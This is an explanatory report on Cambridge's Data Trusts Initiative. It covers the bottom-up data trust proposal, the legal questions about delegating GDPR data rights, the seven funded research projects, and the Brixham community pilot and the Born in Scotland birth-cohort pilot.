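# The Cambridge Data Trusts Initiative: its research grants and pilot projects

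## What a data trust is and what the Initiative offered to fund

The University of Cambridge launched the Data Trusts Initiative in October 2020 to find out whether people can pool their legal rights over data about them and have trustees exercise those rights for them. The Initiative funded seven small research projects in 2021 and three pilots in 2022. One pilot was in the Devon fishing town of Brixham, one concerned a Scottish birth cohort study (research that follows children from pregnancy or birth over many years), and one concerned patients' GP records in England.

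In a data trust, independent trustees manage data, or rights over data, for the benefit of the people the trust serves, called its beneficiaries. These rights come from data protection law, which in the EU and the UK is mostly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them, have it erased in some circumstances and object to some uses of it.

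Suppose two thousand people with epilepsy attend clinics around England, and a company developing a seizure alarm wants their records. Any one patient could ask the clinic for a copy of their record, or object to the clinic sharing it, but this would have little effect on the company. Now suppose all two thousand authorise one trustee to do both for them. She can use their access rights to gather the records into a useful collection. Their rights to object give her bargaining power, because she can withdraw all two thousand people from the deal at once. She tells the company that it may use the records for three years to build the alarm, but may not sell them to insurers. If the company breaks the terms, she objects on everyone's behalf. The patients can take her to court if she turns out to own shares in the company.

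### The 2019 proposal

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, first suggested the idea in *The Guardian* in 2016 and developed it with Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, in their 2019 paper *Bottom-up data Trusts*. They argued that the main danger in giving away personal data is cumulative. Each item is trivial, but over the years the items add up to a detailed picture that strangers can use to judge a person. Legal remedies suit single important decisions, such as a refused mortgage, but few people will go to court over one small decision among many.

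They did not think ownership would help, because other people also have claims on data about a person, and most people lack the time to police what they own. They considered regulation such as the GDPR necessary, but thought it left each person to deal alone with organisations that have collected data from a great many people and can afford experts. Pooling rights is meant to correct that imbalance.

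The reason to use a trust, rather than a contract or a company's promise to behave, is the trustee's fiduciary duty. The law of negligence demands reasonable care, but a trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty. She may draw a fee, but she may not profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with theirs, and if they sue, she has to show that she acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore rejected a rival proposal by the American law professor Jack Balkin, who wanted the companies that collect data to become "information fiduciaries" themselves. Balkin had conceded that the obligations must not be too broad, or the companies might make no money from the data at all. To Delacroix and Lawrence, this showed that a company cannot owe undivided loyalty to its users while it also has to maximise the value of their data for shareholders.

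They wanted many such trusts, competing for members. People differ in how much risk they will accept and what they want their data used for, so one trust might open its members' data to medical research, another might seek the best price for it, and a third might share as little as possible. Dissatisfied members could switch trusts. For this to work, new trusts must be easy to set up, and people's data must be secure, movable between systems, and erasable from any of them.

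The two authors acknowledged that erasure is the weak point. The GDPR grants a right to erasure only in certain circumstances, and an organisation can sometimes refuse because it has an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to use the data. A trustee who cannot withdraw the data has little bargaining power, so the scheme's strength is limited by the rights the law provides.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes access to data, had been using the term "data trust" in a different sense. Between December 2018 and March 2019, the ODI ran three government-funded pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, on food waste and on public services in Greenwich. Hardinges writes in *Data trusts in 2020* that these pilots involved groups of organisations that wanted a trust to look after data they had already collected, whereas a bottom-up trust starts with the people the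 data is about.

The two camps also disagreed about the law. The institute's legal advisers held that trust law was the wrong instrument, largely because data cannot be the property of a trust. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied in October 2019 that a trust could hold people's rights over data, whatever the status of the data itself, and Delacroix and Lawrence agreed. Hardinges, who led the institute's work on data institutions, saw no need to settle the question first, because other legal forms could also impose independence and fiduciary duties. Hardinges's more practical worry was that most of the demand for data trusts so far had come from high-level proposals, and that nobody had established whether ordinary people wanted one or would be willing to serve as trustees.

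### The founding and the two calls for funding

Delacroix, then at the University of Birmingham, and Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, co-chaired the Initiative. Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology hosted it. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that continues the legacy of the founder of the technology publisher IDG, funded it with a donation. The university did not disclose the amount when it announced the Initiative.

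The University of Cambridge publicised the first call, for research, on 17 December 2020, and it closed on 29 January 2021. The Data Trusts Initiative offered up to £15,000 per project to researchers in any discipline, including those outside Cambridge and the UK, as long as they could start almost immediately and report within a year. Every project had to produce a working paper for the Initiative's website and present at least interim findings at a workshop by September 2021. A panel would judge proposals on how much they would contribute to solving the main problems of setting up data trusts, whether the team could deliver in time, and how far they would help build a community of people working on the subject.

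The Initiative referred applicants to its first working paper for problems to study. That paper came out of a workshop on 26 November 2020 and aimed to map the gaps in understanding that research could fill (Data Trusts Initiative, 2020). In a second paper, the Data Trusts Initiative (2021) restated the problems: how to reconcile what individuals want with what their community wants, what safeguards to add to those of trust law, how to make trusts accessible to everyone, and how to pay for them. A grant of £15,000 could fund a team to study one of these questions for some months, but not to set up a trust.

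The second call, for pilot projects, opened on 28 July 2021 and took expressions of interest until 30 September. The Data Trusts Initiative was "open to bids of up to £100-150,000" and would settle exact figures with applicants later. Individuals, community groups, charities, public bodies and companies could apply, from any sector and any country. Shortlisted applicants would submit a full application, and Cambridge would run due diligence checks. The grant could cover only the costs of establishing and maintaining the pilot, such as staff, training, events, travel and software, and projects had to spend or return the money by 31 December 2022. Successful applicants would also get expert advice, workshops and contacts to help them overcome practical obstacles.

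The timetable was tight. Interim findings from the research projects were due in September 2021, the same month as the pilots' expressions of interest, so the research could inform the pilots' later work but could do little to inform their bids. Gardner (2022) announced the first two pilots for the university on 15 March 2022. That left nine and a half months before the spending deadline to find trustees, settle a legal form, sign up members and reach an agreement with whoever held the data.

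Gardner gave neither the sums awarded nor the number of applicants, and no published figure for either has been found. The £15,000 and the £100,000–150,000 are limits on what applicants could request, so multiplying them by the number of projects would not give the Initiative's spending. There is also no sign of a later funding round. The last item on the University of Cambridge news page for the Initiative dates from March 2022, but the page also has no item on the third pilot, so the lack of news about a later round is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

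### What a pilot had to deliver

The Data Trusts Initiative said it would assess applications by their ability to deliver three functions: collective action, independent stewardship of data rights by a trustee, and strong safeguards based on the trustee's fiduciary duty and the courts. Its call only briefly described what each would look like in a running pilot, but the second working paper and the 2019 article give enough detail to infer this.

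Collective action means that people gain influence over how their data is used by acting together. The Data Trusts Initiative compared it to the land societies of the nineteenth century, whose members pooled their money to buy freehold land and with it gained the right to vote. In a working pilot, a known number of people would have joined and handed over data or rights, and some organisation would have accepted different terms, or a refusal, because it had to deal with them as a group. A public workshop about data can be a sensible first step, but its participants have not yet pooled their data or rights.

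Independent stewardship requires a trustee, either a person or a body, who decides who may use the data and on what conditions. The trustee must be independent of both the organisation that holds the data and the one that wants to use it. In the epilepsy example, the clinic's director of research could not serve as trustee, however well disposed to the patients. An advisory panel would not be enough either if the clinic could overrule it.

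A data trust should have a deed or constitution that imposes the duty of loyalty on the trustees and states to whom they owe it. A beneficiary who thinks the trustees have broken that duty should be able to go to court. Trust law in England and other common law countries already provides most of these safeguards, but a project that chose another legal form would have to write in equivalent duties. An ethics code could supplement these safeguards but not replace them, because beneficiaries cannot sue on a code that has no legal force.

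Applicants did not have to commit to trust law in advance. The University of Cambridge's *Pilot Funding Expression of Interest Questions* (2021) listed five possible answers on legal structure, including that the applicants had considered trust law and preferred something else, and that they had not looked into the matter yet. Applicants could also answer that they had no user base, or that stakeholders would have minimal involvement in decisions about access, and the form stated that there were no right or wrong answers. The Initiative used these questions to learn how far along each idea was and what help it would need. It is therefore fair to judge the pilots by whether they performed the three functions rather than by whether they were trusts in the strict legal sense.

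Even so, this was a hard standard to meet in 2021. Between August and October of that year, while the pilot call was open and just after it closed, the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and the Open Data Institute looked for data trusts around the world. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) reports on their survey of 22 practitioners, who were building or running data trusts or something similar, and 23 experts. Their definition of a data trust was close to the Initiative's own, which reflects a connection between the two projects. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had commissioned the work, and according to ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative*, Lawrence's research group at Cambridge helped to scope it.

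The survey split that definition into six functions, including a platform for pooling data, the negotiation of terms, expert trustees and strong fiduciary duties. On average, practitioners said their projects performed between four and five of the six, and seven practitioners claimed all six. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute then checked those seven projects and could not confirm any of them as an active data trust. One had given no name, two were not yet active, two made technology for other people's data trusts, and one preferred not to call itself a data trust. The seventh was Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get the data their platforms collect about them. It was active and did much of what a data trust should do, but the researchers found no clear evidence of trustees with fiduciary duties, and the organisation agreed with them.

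The 45 respondents were the people most likely to know of a data trust, but they chose to answer and nearly three quarters of them worked in Europe, so their answers cannot prove that none existed anywhere. Some of the experts described the concept as "somewhat of a fantasy". Two thirds of the experts had frequently seen projects that let people pool data, but they had rarely seen the other five functions in practice, which is where the difficulty lay. Among the practitioners, appointing expert trustees was the function that the fewest projects claimed, and only one respondent reported having looked into how trust law might apply.

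## The seven research projects funded in 2021

The seven teams that won research grants studied practical questions that the 2019 proposal had left open, especially whether people can legally hand their data rights to a trustee. The Data Trusts Initiative described the projects in *Developing a data trusts research agenda* (June 2021), while the teams were still working.

| Question | Leader | Institution | Sector or jurisdiction |
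|---|---|---|---|
| What do recent cases show about how to run a data trust? | Aline Blankertz | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | Germany, several sectors |
| Can data trusts increase participation in health research? | Jessica Bell, with Melissa Wake | University of Warwick | Birth cohort studies |
| How might data trusts work in cities? | Bilyana Petkova | University of Graz | Graz, Austria |
| Can data trusts support civic life and care for the local environment? | Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick | charlick + nicholson architects | A small coastal town |
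| How can people create data trusts under civil law? | Jessica Leblanc | TIESS | Quebec |
| Does the GDPR let people mandate their data rights? | Jef Ausloos, Sylvie Delacroix, Alexandra Giannopoulou, Heleen Janssen | Universities of Amsterdam, Leuven, Birmingham and Cambridge | European Union |
| Which mix of technology and law gives people more control? | James Kingston | Dataswift | Social media data |

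The grants to Bell and to the architects led to pilots. Two of the other five projects are the best documented. Members of the project on mandates published a journal article, and Blankertz's project matches a policy brief on regulation.

### Whether people can mandate their data rights

If the clinics in the epilepsy example can insist that each patient write in personally, the trustee is only an adviser. She needs a mandate from every patient authorising her to exercise that patient's data rights, and the clinics must be required to honour it.

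Chapter III of the GDPR gives people rights against the organisations that hold their data, but the regulation does not specify whether someone else can exercise those rights for them. Chapter VIII, on remedies, does mention representatives. Under Article 80, a person may mandate a non-profit body to lodge a complaint. EU member states may also let such bodies complain without a mandate, as the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, explains.

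The third chapter of the GDPR does not say whether people can exercise their data rights through a representative, and readers disagree about what this omission means. One reading is that the legislators explicitly permitted representation for complaints and therefore meant to exclude it elsewhere. The other is that they had no need to permit it, because the general law already lets people appoint someone to act for them. *Amplifying Privacy* (2021), a paper on research that uses delegated access requests, defends the second reading, arguing that legal representation goes back to Roman law and that nothing in the GDPR limits it.

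Giannopoulou, Ausloos and colleagues (2022) also concluded, in *Intermediating data rights exercises*, that people can mandate someone else to exercise their data rights. Delacroix, the Initiative's co-chair, was one of the four authors. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and nobody can give a fundamental right away. They argued that a mandate leaves the right with the person who grants it, just as a client who instructs a solicitor to sue still owns the claim.

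The four authors thought existing civil law already contained most of what mandates require. Contract law and fiduciary duties both have long traditions and could govern the relationship. But they did not think contract law would be enough by itself. A person who signs a mandate is vulnerable to both the organisation that holds the data and the intermediary, so they wanted institutional safeguards that make intermediaries accountable. This is a scholarly argument, and an organisation that receives a trustee's letter can still disagree with it.

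The strength of the trustee's position depends on which right she wants to use. Access is the easiest case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has advised that people can make access requests through a third party, who must produce evidence of authority such as a signed letter or a power of attorney. According to the UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025), Worker Info Exchange has submitted thousands of access requests for gig workers. The British campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *ORG responses to data intermediaries and data brokers consultations* that it has also exercised people's right of access. It cites Article 80(1) as its authority, but this is a generous reading because the article is about complaints and remedies.

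The right to portability, which lets people have their data moved to another service in a usable format, is more contested. A trust would want to use this right to build up a pool of data. The UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) reports that many people think the right cannot be delegated because the law does not explicitly allow it, and that organisations cite this ambiguity when they reject intermediaries' requests.

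The same document lists rectification, erasure, restriction and objection among the rights with no explicit permission for delegation. The argument from the general law of representation applies to these rights as much as to access, but Worker Info Exchange and Open Rights Group made delegated requests only for access. Yet a trustee gets most of her bargaining power from the rights to erasure and objection.

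The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and it is hard to see how members could give that kind of consent to deals their trustee has yet to negotiate. The trust could ask them to approve each deal, but then they would have to read the terms and conditions themselves, which the trustee was supposed to do for them.

After a refusal, UK law explicitly allows people to delegate the tasks of complaining to the regulator, seeking court remedies and claiming compensation. A non-profit trust can therefore get round the problem, though slowly, by making a request, waiting for the organisation to refuse, and complaining on its members' behalf.

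### What EU and UK law have settled since

The EU adopted the Data Governance Act in 2022, with rules for businesses that help people and organisations share data. Prighter's *Recital 30*, a copy of one passage of the Act's preamble, describes providers that would "assist individuals in exercising their rights". Its list, which is not meant to be complete, includes giving and withdrawing consent, access, rectification, erasure, restriction and portability, but not the right to object. Assisting people is also less than acting in their place, and a preamble explains a law without creating rights. The UK government understands the Act to presuppose that third parties can exercise these rights. If so, EU legislators relied on an answer to the mandate question that they did not put into law.

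The Act requires intermediaries to notify a regulator before they start operating. If the regulator confirms that they comply, they may display a common logo. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to make registration voluntary and to stop requiring businesses to provide these services through a separate legal entity. The UK government's account of the proposal does not mention adding a right to delegate to the GDPR.

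The UK government asked for evidence between March and May 2025 and got 59 full responses. Most respondents thought the law on intermediaries was unclear, and some wanted it to say explicitly that people can delegate their rights. Many also complained about the organisations that hold the data, some of which demanded disproportionate amounts of information before acting on a request. Those organisations replied that they had to be sure requests were genuine. Both could be right, since a company that doesn't want to hand over data has an incentive to check identities thoroughly.

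The government followed this with a consultation in June 2026. It conceded that people can interpret the UK GDPR as already allowing intermediaries to exercise these rights, but thought that fully removing the doubt would probably require legislation. The most direct option was to amend the UK GDPR to state that people can delegate all their rights under Chapter III. Another was to authorise intermediaries and require organisations to process their requests to a defined standard. New ICO guidance would be quicker, but the government admitted that earlier guidance had not changed organisations' behaviour as intended.

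A data trust would gain most from an amendment combined with a duty on organisations to respond. The consultation focused mainly on portability and the new businesses it might support, so a scheme built around portability could leave a trustee no better able to object on members' behalf.

medConfidential (2026), a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, opposed new legislation altogether. It pointed out that the NHS has had information intermediaries for more than thirty years. In its experience, they have to turn a profit and so compete to allow uses of data that others refuse. That is a good reason to worry about commercial intermediaries. It is a weaker argument against clarifying the law for trusts, because companies that pass on data for the NHS do not need patients to delegate their rights.

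The consultation closed on 31 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology opened consultation* (2026), and no government decision has been found. More than five years after the Initiative funded research on the question, trustees in either jurisdiction have a good argument that mandates are valid, but no statute confirming this for the rights they most need.

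### Whether people should rely on a trustee

Even if the law settled the matter, people might be unwise to sign. Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, accepted much of the case for data trusts. They estimated that about 5,000 organisations process an average person's data, more than anyone has time to check, and noted that a regulator can examine only the largest operations. A trustee could act without asking for consent each time and could consider data about groups, which individual rights do not cover.

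Van der Sloot and Keymolen base their objection on the nature of trust, which means depending on someone for something important without being able to control what they do. People can do this with hospitals and banks because audits and oversight boards check those institutions on their behalf. Most of the risks with data are hidden, so someone who cannot tell what a platform does with their data may also be unable to tell what a trustee has allowed. Van der Sloot and Keymolen asked who would make sure that trustees were loyal, and whose interests should prevail when members' interests conflict with society's. They also asked whether organisations might use trust-based arrangements to get around restrictive legal rules.

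The fiduciary duty in Delacroix and Lawrence's design partly addresses this problem: a trustee could not sacrifice members' interests to the general good unless the trust's terms allowed it, and members could sue her. But a member would have to suspect a breach before suing, and if breaches are invisible, no member may suspect one. Regular audits would help more than the right to sue, and they fit the institutional safeguards that Giannopoulou and colleagues asked for.

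The worry about circumvention applies most to trusts whose trustees can consent to uses of data on behalf of thousands of people. Such consent removes a legal restriction, and a company might well prefer to persuade one trustee rather than all of those people. The worry applies less when a trustee objects to a use of data or has data erased, because this adds to the restrictions the law already imposes. Van der Sloot and Keymolen acknowledged that data trusts started by the people concerned differ from those set up from above, but they analysed data trusts as a single ideal type, so their article does not separate the risks of these two kinds of trustee power.

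### Data trusts under civil law

Trust law belongs to the common law tradition of England and its former colonies. Most of continental Europe uses civil law, and some civil law countries have no equivalent of the trustee's duty of undivided loyalty. Participants in the Initiative's research workshop expected those countries to need substitutes for data trusts.

Quebec is an exception because its Civil Code allows a trust to exist for a purpose of general interest, without named beneficiaries. Jessica Leblanc, of the Quebec social economy organisation TIESS, set out to draft a model constituting act, the document that founds such a trust. It would state the trust's purpose, which rights people could transfer to it, and how its trustees would be held accountable.

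A purpose trust suits data that concerns a whole community. A trust for improving air quality in a district, for example, would not need to list everyone who benefits. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take a disloyal trustee to court. Without a list of beneficiaries, Leblanc's document would have to give that role to someone. The Data Trusts Initiative noted that a fixed purpose also makes it harder for the trust to adapt. If a valuable new use for the data turns up, the trustees may find that the founding act does not cover it. The Initiative returned to the subject of Quebec in a July 2022 blog post, *Social Data Trusts: A Governance Model*.

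Countries without Quebec's code could use contracts, but the drafters would have to write the duty of loyalty into each agreement. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *Principles for a Data Economy* (2021), a set of model rules, includes a principle on "data trust contracts". Giannopoulou and colleagues also found that existing civil law, including contract law, provides the means to regulate mandates.

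### City trusts and the German use cases

Bilyana Petkova, of the University of Graz, planned to work out how to create a civic data trust in that city. Her project combined urban law with data protection law, because a city trust has to satisfy both. Data about how people travel, for example, comes under both the GDPR and local transport rules. She also wanted to know whether trusts in different cities could share data.

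The work seems to have moved to Italy. In July 2022 the Initiative's blog announced a post called *Italy as a Testbed for an Urban Data Trust in Europe*, about mobility data held by private companies such as ride-sharing firms. No copy of the post has been found, so it is unclear whether the project produced a design for Graz or for any Italian city.

*Reflections on the Data Governance Act* (2023) points out that the Act covers only services that aim to establish commercial relationships, and leaves out other data sharing by public bodies. A free trust run by a city council for its residents would probably not be bound by the Act. It would also lack the official recognition that might persuade a ride-sharing company to take it seriously.

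Aline Blankertz, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, planned to compare four use cases to see which technical, economic and legal factors affect how data trusts operate. In July 2021 she and the law professor Louisa Specht published a brief on four use cases, *What regulation for data trusts should look like*. They also wrote a German brief for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Neue Modelle ermöglichen* (2021). The Initiative's grant does not appear in the English brief's summary, but the brief's author, think tank, date and number of cases match the funded project.

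Blankertz and Specht argued against a single set of rules for all data trusts, which was their complaint about the draft Data Governance Act. As Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *On regulation for data trusts* summarises their proposals, the rules should depend on how risky a use is and how much encouragement it needs:

- Medical data is valuable for research but very sensitive. They wanted a clear legal basis for research with data from a trust, security certified under state supervision, and a ban on access for insurers and advertisers.
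- Personal information management systems help consumers enforce their rights. Few consumers had taken them up, and large platforms found them easy to circumvent. The authors proposed to certify trustworthy systems and then oblige platforms to cooperate with them.
- Product passports record what a product contains as it moves along the supply chain, so that others can reuse or recycle it. They saw no obvious need for restrictions, and suggested that governments ask for passports in their own purchasing.
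- Agricultural data can raise yields and save resources. The obstacle was farmers' hesitation about going digital, so they recommended incentives, such as opening up more government data.

Blankertz and Specht's proposal for personal information management systems is relevant to the mandate question. Once certified, a system could grant or refuse consent for its users, much as California lets consumers appoint "authorized agents". California does not accredit these agents, but a business may ask an agent for proof of permission and check with the consumer directly. Under the proposal, systems would be checked in advance, through certification, which would give platforms less excuse for delay.

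Blankertz and Specht disagreed with the Initiative's founders, Delacroix and Lawrence, who had ruled out trustees with a commercial stake in the data. They counted any organisation that lawfully manages data for others as a data trust, and they thought some organisations with a commercial stake could still be trustworthy. They warned that strict neutrality would leave only governments able to run data trusts, because nobody else would have a reason to. Because they defined data trusts so broadly, their four cases are more informative about data intermediaries in general than about trusts with fiduciary duties. Their question about incentives is still hard for the founders to answer, since somebody has to pay for a trustee who may not profit from the data.

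### A trust built on personal data accounts

James Kingston, of the data company Dataswift, proposed to build a proof of concept for a trust based on personal data accounts. Each member would have an account, an online store in which they keep data about themselves and decide who may use it. Kingston wanted to find out what members would place in the trust, how they would do so, and who would govern it.

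The accounts would let a trustee open or close access to many members' data without writing to the organisation that first collected it. The Data Trusts Initiative thought such technology could be especially useful where data protection law is weak or the courts cannot enforce it. The mandate question would remain, because getting data into the account may require an access or portability request, and closing the account does not affect the copy that the platform keeps.

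Kingston's test case was a hypothetical one involving social media data. Such a prototype can show that the software and the legal documents fit together, but not that a social media company would cooperate. The Initiative discussed this combination again in a May 2022 blog post, *Helping data trusts manage personal data*.

### The workshop of June 2021

The project leaders met on 29 June 2021 to compare their work. The Initiative's summary of the discussion identifies several conflicts that anyone designing a data trust would have to resolve, but it does not record an agreed position.

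One tension was between delegation and participation. People join a trust so that a professional trustee will make decisions they have no time for, yet a data trust is also supposed to give them more say over their data. The founders would have to decide which questions go to the members. Members might vote on whether to deal with insurers at all and leave the details of each contract to the trustee. The Initiative cited UK Biobank, a charitable company that looks after data from more than half a million research participants, as an example of combining public engagement with institutional safeguards.

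A related difficulty was how much say members should have in a trust's direction. The leaders wanted wide participation, but also firm limits on what a trust may do. Members may want different things, so a trust needs a way to settle conflicts. It must also be stable enough for people to rely on and flexible enough to respond when technology or its members' wishes change.

The freedom to switch trusts, which the 2019 proposal relied on, was also a problem because, according to the workshop summary, easy transfers could destabilise a trust. If the seizure-alarm company has paid to use two thousand records for three years and half the patients leave after one, the trustee can no longer deliver what she promised. Notice periods would reduce the risk but weaken the members' power over her.

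The leaders also discussed why anyone would join. Few people understand how organisations use their data, and fewer have heard of data trusts. The Initiative suggested starting from the data that a particular community already produces and cares about, and asking what its members would gain from sharing it. The call for pilots opened a month later.

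## Brixham and Born in Scotland, the two pilots announced first

Two of the seven teams that won research grants in 2021 later ran pilots. Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, the architects who had studied data trusts for a small coastal town, ran theirs in Brixham. Jessica Bell, of the University of Warwick, had studied health research and based hers on a Scottish birth cohort.

### A community trust for Brixham

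Nicholson and Charlick came to the subject through placemaking, which means planning and improving public places with the people who use them. According to the Data Trusts Initiative, they researched how to involve residents in decisions about data and how data could contribute to conservation. They do not seem to have published their reasons for choosing Brixham. One obvious advantage of a small town is that its residents already share a harbour, a housing market and a council, so a trust would start with people who have some common interests.

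The pilot that Gardner announced in March 2022 was meant to help residents exercise their data rights and decide together how to use local data. The team would ask them how data could help with placemaking, the environment, health and wellbeing, and cutting the town's emissions to net zero.

A trustee would have very different powers over different parts of this data. Health records and household energy readings are about identifiable people, who could ask a trustee to exercise their data rights. If three hundred households let her collect their smart-meter readings, she could find out which streets lose the most heat and offer the readings to an insulation firm in return for a lower price. Measurements of sea temperature or air quality are not about anyone, so residents have no data rights over them to pool. A Brixham trust could still look after these measurements if whoever held them agreed,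 but it would then resemble the Open Data Institute's 2019 pilots more than the bottom-up trust that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed.

The architects ran the pilot as Prospect Brixham. In May 2022 they announced on its website a year-long project to establish a community data trust, and invited residents to sign up for news of events, workshops and a data challenge competition. They also published short articles that used data to describe the town. One reported that Torbay, the district that includes Brixham, has about 16 people for every area of land the size of a football pitch. Another covered the cost of heating a home as winter approached.

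This is a reasonable way to interest people who have never heard of a data trust. But population density is a public statistic, so people can use it without pooling any rights. There is no public record of how many people came to the events, who won the competition, or whether any residents later shared their own data.

In July 2022 the participation charity Involve led a workshop for the Data Trusts Initiative on how to build public participation into the running of the pilot trusts. In October the Brixham team described their experience in a post on the Initiative's blog, *Placemaking with data*. They presented the trust as a new form of civic institution that arises from exploring a community's data. Starting with exploration and forming the institution later fits what Prospect Brixham was doing that year. No copy of the post has been found, so the lessons the team drew are unknown.

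### Prospect Brixham as a community interest company

The architects also founded a company, Prospect Brixham. Its entry in the UK's company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC (14250019)*, shows that it was incorporated on 22 July 2022. It is a community interest company, a British type of limited company for businesses meant to benefit a community. Brixham Future, which organises murals and other small regeneration projects in the town, is also a community interest company. Prospect Brixham is limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders, only members who promise to contribute a fixed sum if it fails.

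A community interest company has an "asset lock", which stops it from giving away its property or selling it for less than it is worth, except to the community or to a body with a similar lock. A public regulator supervises these companies and can remove their directors.

These rules protect the community's money better than they would protect its data. Even if data counts as property, which lawyers dispute, the asset lock permits a sale at the full market price. A company could sell residents' energy readings to an insurer and spend the proceeds on the harbour without breaking the lock, although it would still have to comply with data protection law. A trustee could not make that sale if the trust deed ruled out insurers.

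Company directors owe their duties to the company, while trustees owe theirs to the beneficiaries. A Brixham resident who thought the directors had misused the town's data could complain to the regulator, but could not normally sue them for disloyalty to residents.

A community interest company can still be part of a data trust, because a company can act as a trustee. Residents could sign a deed appointing Prospect Brixham to manage their data rights, and it would then owe them a trustee's duties. There is no public record of such a deed. Companies House lists two officers, both directors: Charlick, from the day of incorporation, and Nicholson, from August 2023. The people who ran the pilot therefore also run the company, and nobody seems to have named any independent trustees.

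The company probably did little during the pilot. Endole's *Prospect Brixham Cic*, a summary of its filings, shows dormant accounts for the period up to the end of 2023. A company may file these only if it has had no significant financial transactions, so the Initiative's grant must have gone through someone else, perhaps the architects' practice. A dormant company could hold data or mandates, but there is no public record that any resident placed either with Prospect Brixham. At the end of 2024 it had about £20,800 in the bank and owed the same amount, so some money had begun to pass through it.

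The company is still active but apparently isn't working on a trust for Brixham. It is a partner in the University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us*, a 2026 project that also involves the University of Cambridge. The researchers want residents of Plymouth and Hastings to combine public statistics with accounts of how they experience their neighbourhoods, and to use the result to influence local decisions. This continues the placemaking side of the Brixham pilot. The university says people will help collect, interpret and care for data, but it doesn't mention trustees or pooling data rights.

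### The Born in Scotland cohort and broad consent

Bell led the second pilot with Rebecca Reynolds of the University of Edinburgh, who ran the cohort study, and Ann Hagell of the Association for Young People's Health, a charity. Unlike the Brixham team, they had a defined body of personal data to work with.

The cohort of about 1,000 women was meant to test methods for a later study of 100,000 pregnant women and their children, according to *Born in Scotland in the 2020s*, a record kept by UKRI, the UK's public research funder. The researchers take most of their data from what the NHS already collects, namely medical histories, scans, complications and details of the birth. They keep blood left over from routine tests and, if the mother separately agrees, analyse her DNA. They planned to follow the children by linking these records to later health and school data, using the identification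 number that the Scottish health service gives each patient.

Such studies usually depend on broad consent. Participants agree at the start to a general kind of research, without knowing which projects will follow, and may withdraw later. Researchers have little alternative, because they cannot describe future projects in advance. But a mother gives this consent during pregnancy, for a child who will later form their own views. Bell (2025), in *Data Trusts for Health Research*, also linked the limitations of broad consent to the blurring boundary between public and private research and to the growing range of uses for health data.

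The first women to join received the University of Edinburgh's information sheet, *Born in Scotland in the 2020s* (2022). They could choose which data and samples to contribute. Those who left could let the researchers keep everything collected so far, let them keep it and also collect data from the postnatal check, or have everything removed. Participants could not stay in the study while refusing one particular use, such as a project with a drug company.

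A trust could fill this gap. In an infographic for participants, the University of Warwick proposed independent trustees who would check that researchers kept to the agreed purposes. The trustees could also decide about unforeseen uses. If a fitness-tracker company asked in 2035 to link its data to the cohort's, the trustees could consult the mothers and the older children, then refuse or set conditions. Researchers would benefit too, since they often do not know what participants would find acceptable.

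This is harder because children and their parents may disagree. *Perceptions, attitudes, and concerns of underrepresented groups*, a review of earlier studies, found that young people wanted to make more of these decisions themselves as they matured, and in two studies they felt ready to contribute to medical decisions at around 14. Parents in several of the groups reviewed wanted to keep control. A pregnancy record is about both mother and child, so a mother might want it kept in the study while her teenager wants it removed. Trust law requires the trustee to treat them even-handedly but does not specify whose wishes should prevail. The founders would have to settle that in the deed, for instance by setting an age at which the child's wishes take priority.

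Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, looked for lessons in biobanks, which store samples and data for research. They distinguished "upstream" participation, before a biobank starts operating, from participation that continues while it operates, and warned that both need careful design. Workshops held before a trust exists can help write its rules, but a child who is still a baby cannot take part in them. To give that child a say, the trust would need a procedure that is still running and funded fifteen years later.

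The law also limits what a trustee could do. The University of Edinburgh warned the women in the 2022 sheet that it could not let them see or change the data it held about them, because it had to manage the records in specific ways for the research to be reliable. UK law allows researchers to refuse requests to see or correct data, and objections to its use, where these would seriously impair their work. A trustee cannot exercise a right that her beneficiaries do not have, so she would have to rely mainly on their freedom to withdraw. Hundreds of mothers willing to leave together would be a serious threat to the study, but their withdrawal would do little about anonymised data that researchers elsewhere had already received. To have a regular say over who uses the data, the trustee would need an agreement with the university and the health board.

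### What the Scottish team did and found

The Association for Young People's Health ran focus groups with young people from diverse backgrounds, and the Edinburgh researchers recruited cohort participants for other focus groups. In May 2023 the team held a symposium at Warwick, where they compared lessons with the Brixham team and the team working on GP records. They also commissioned a three-minute animation about data trusts. According to UKRI, the team had discussed a "dashboard" for a data trust with an app company and had asked about training for "future trustees".

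The Open Collective Foundation, an American non-profit, then awarded $75,000 for work during 2024 with Generation Victoria, an Australian birth cohort. Bell describes the whole project as funded by the Data Trusts Initiative from 2021 to 2025, although the original spending deadline was December 2022. Her dates may cover everything from the research grant onwards, since the foundation funded the later work.

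Early in 2025 the team was still seeking participants' views on the idea. In the University of Edinburgh's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025), written in February, the researchers invited up to 15 cohort members to a focus group, where they would watch the animation and discuss what they would want a data trust to achieve and whether they would trust one with their health data.

The team does not seem to have published what the young people or the parents told them. Bell planned to present the main findings at an Australasian bioethics conference in December 2025, but the talk was cancelled. Her abstract gives no results, only the topics: how participants in Scotland and Australia wanted others to govern their data, whether trusteeship should become a profession, how to involve children, and what new data a trust might make it possible to collect or link. A group of 15 volunteers could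 in any case show what concerns parents have, but not how many parents share them.

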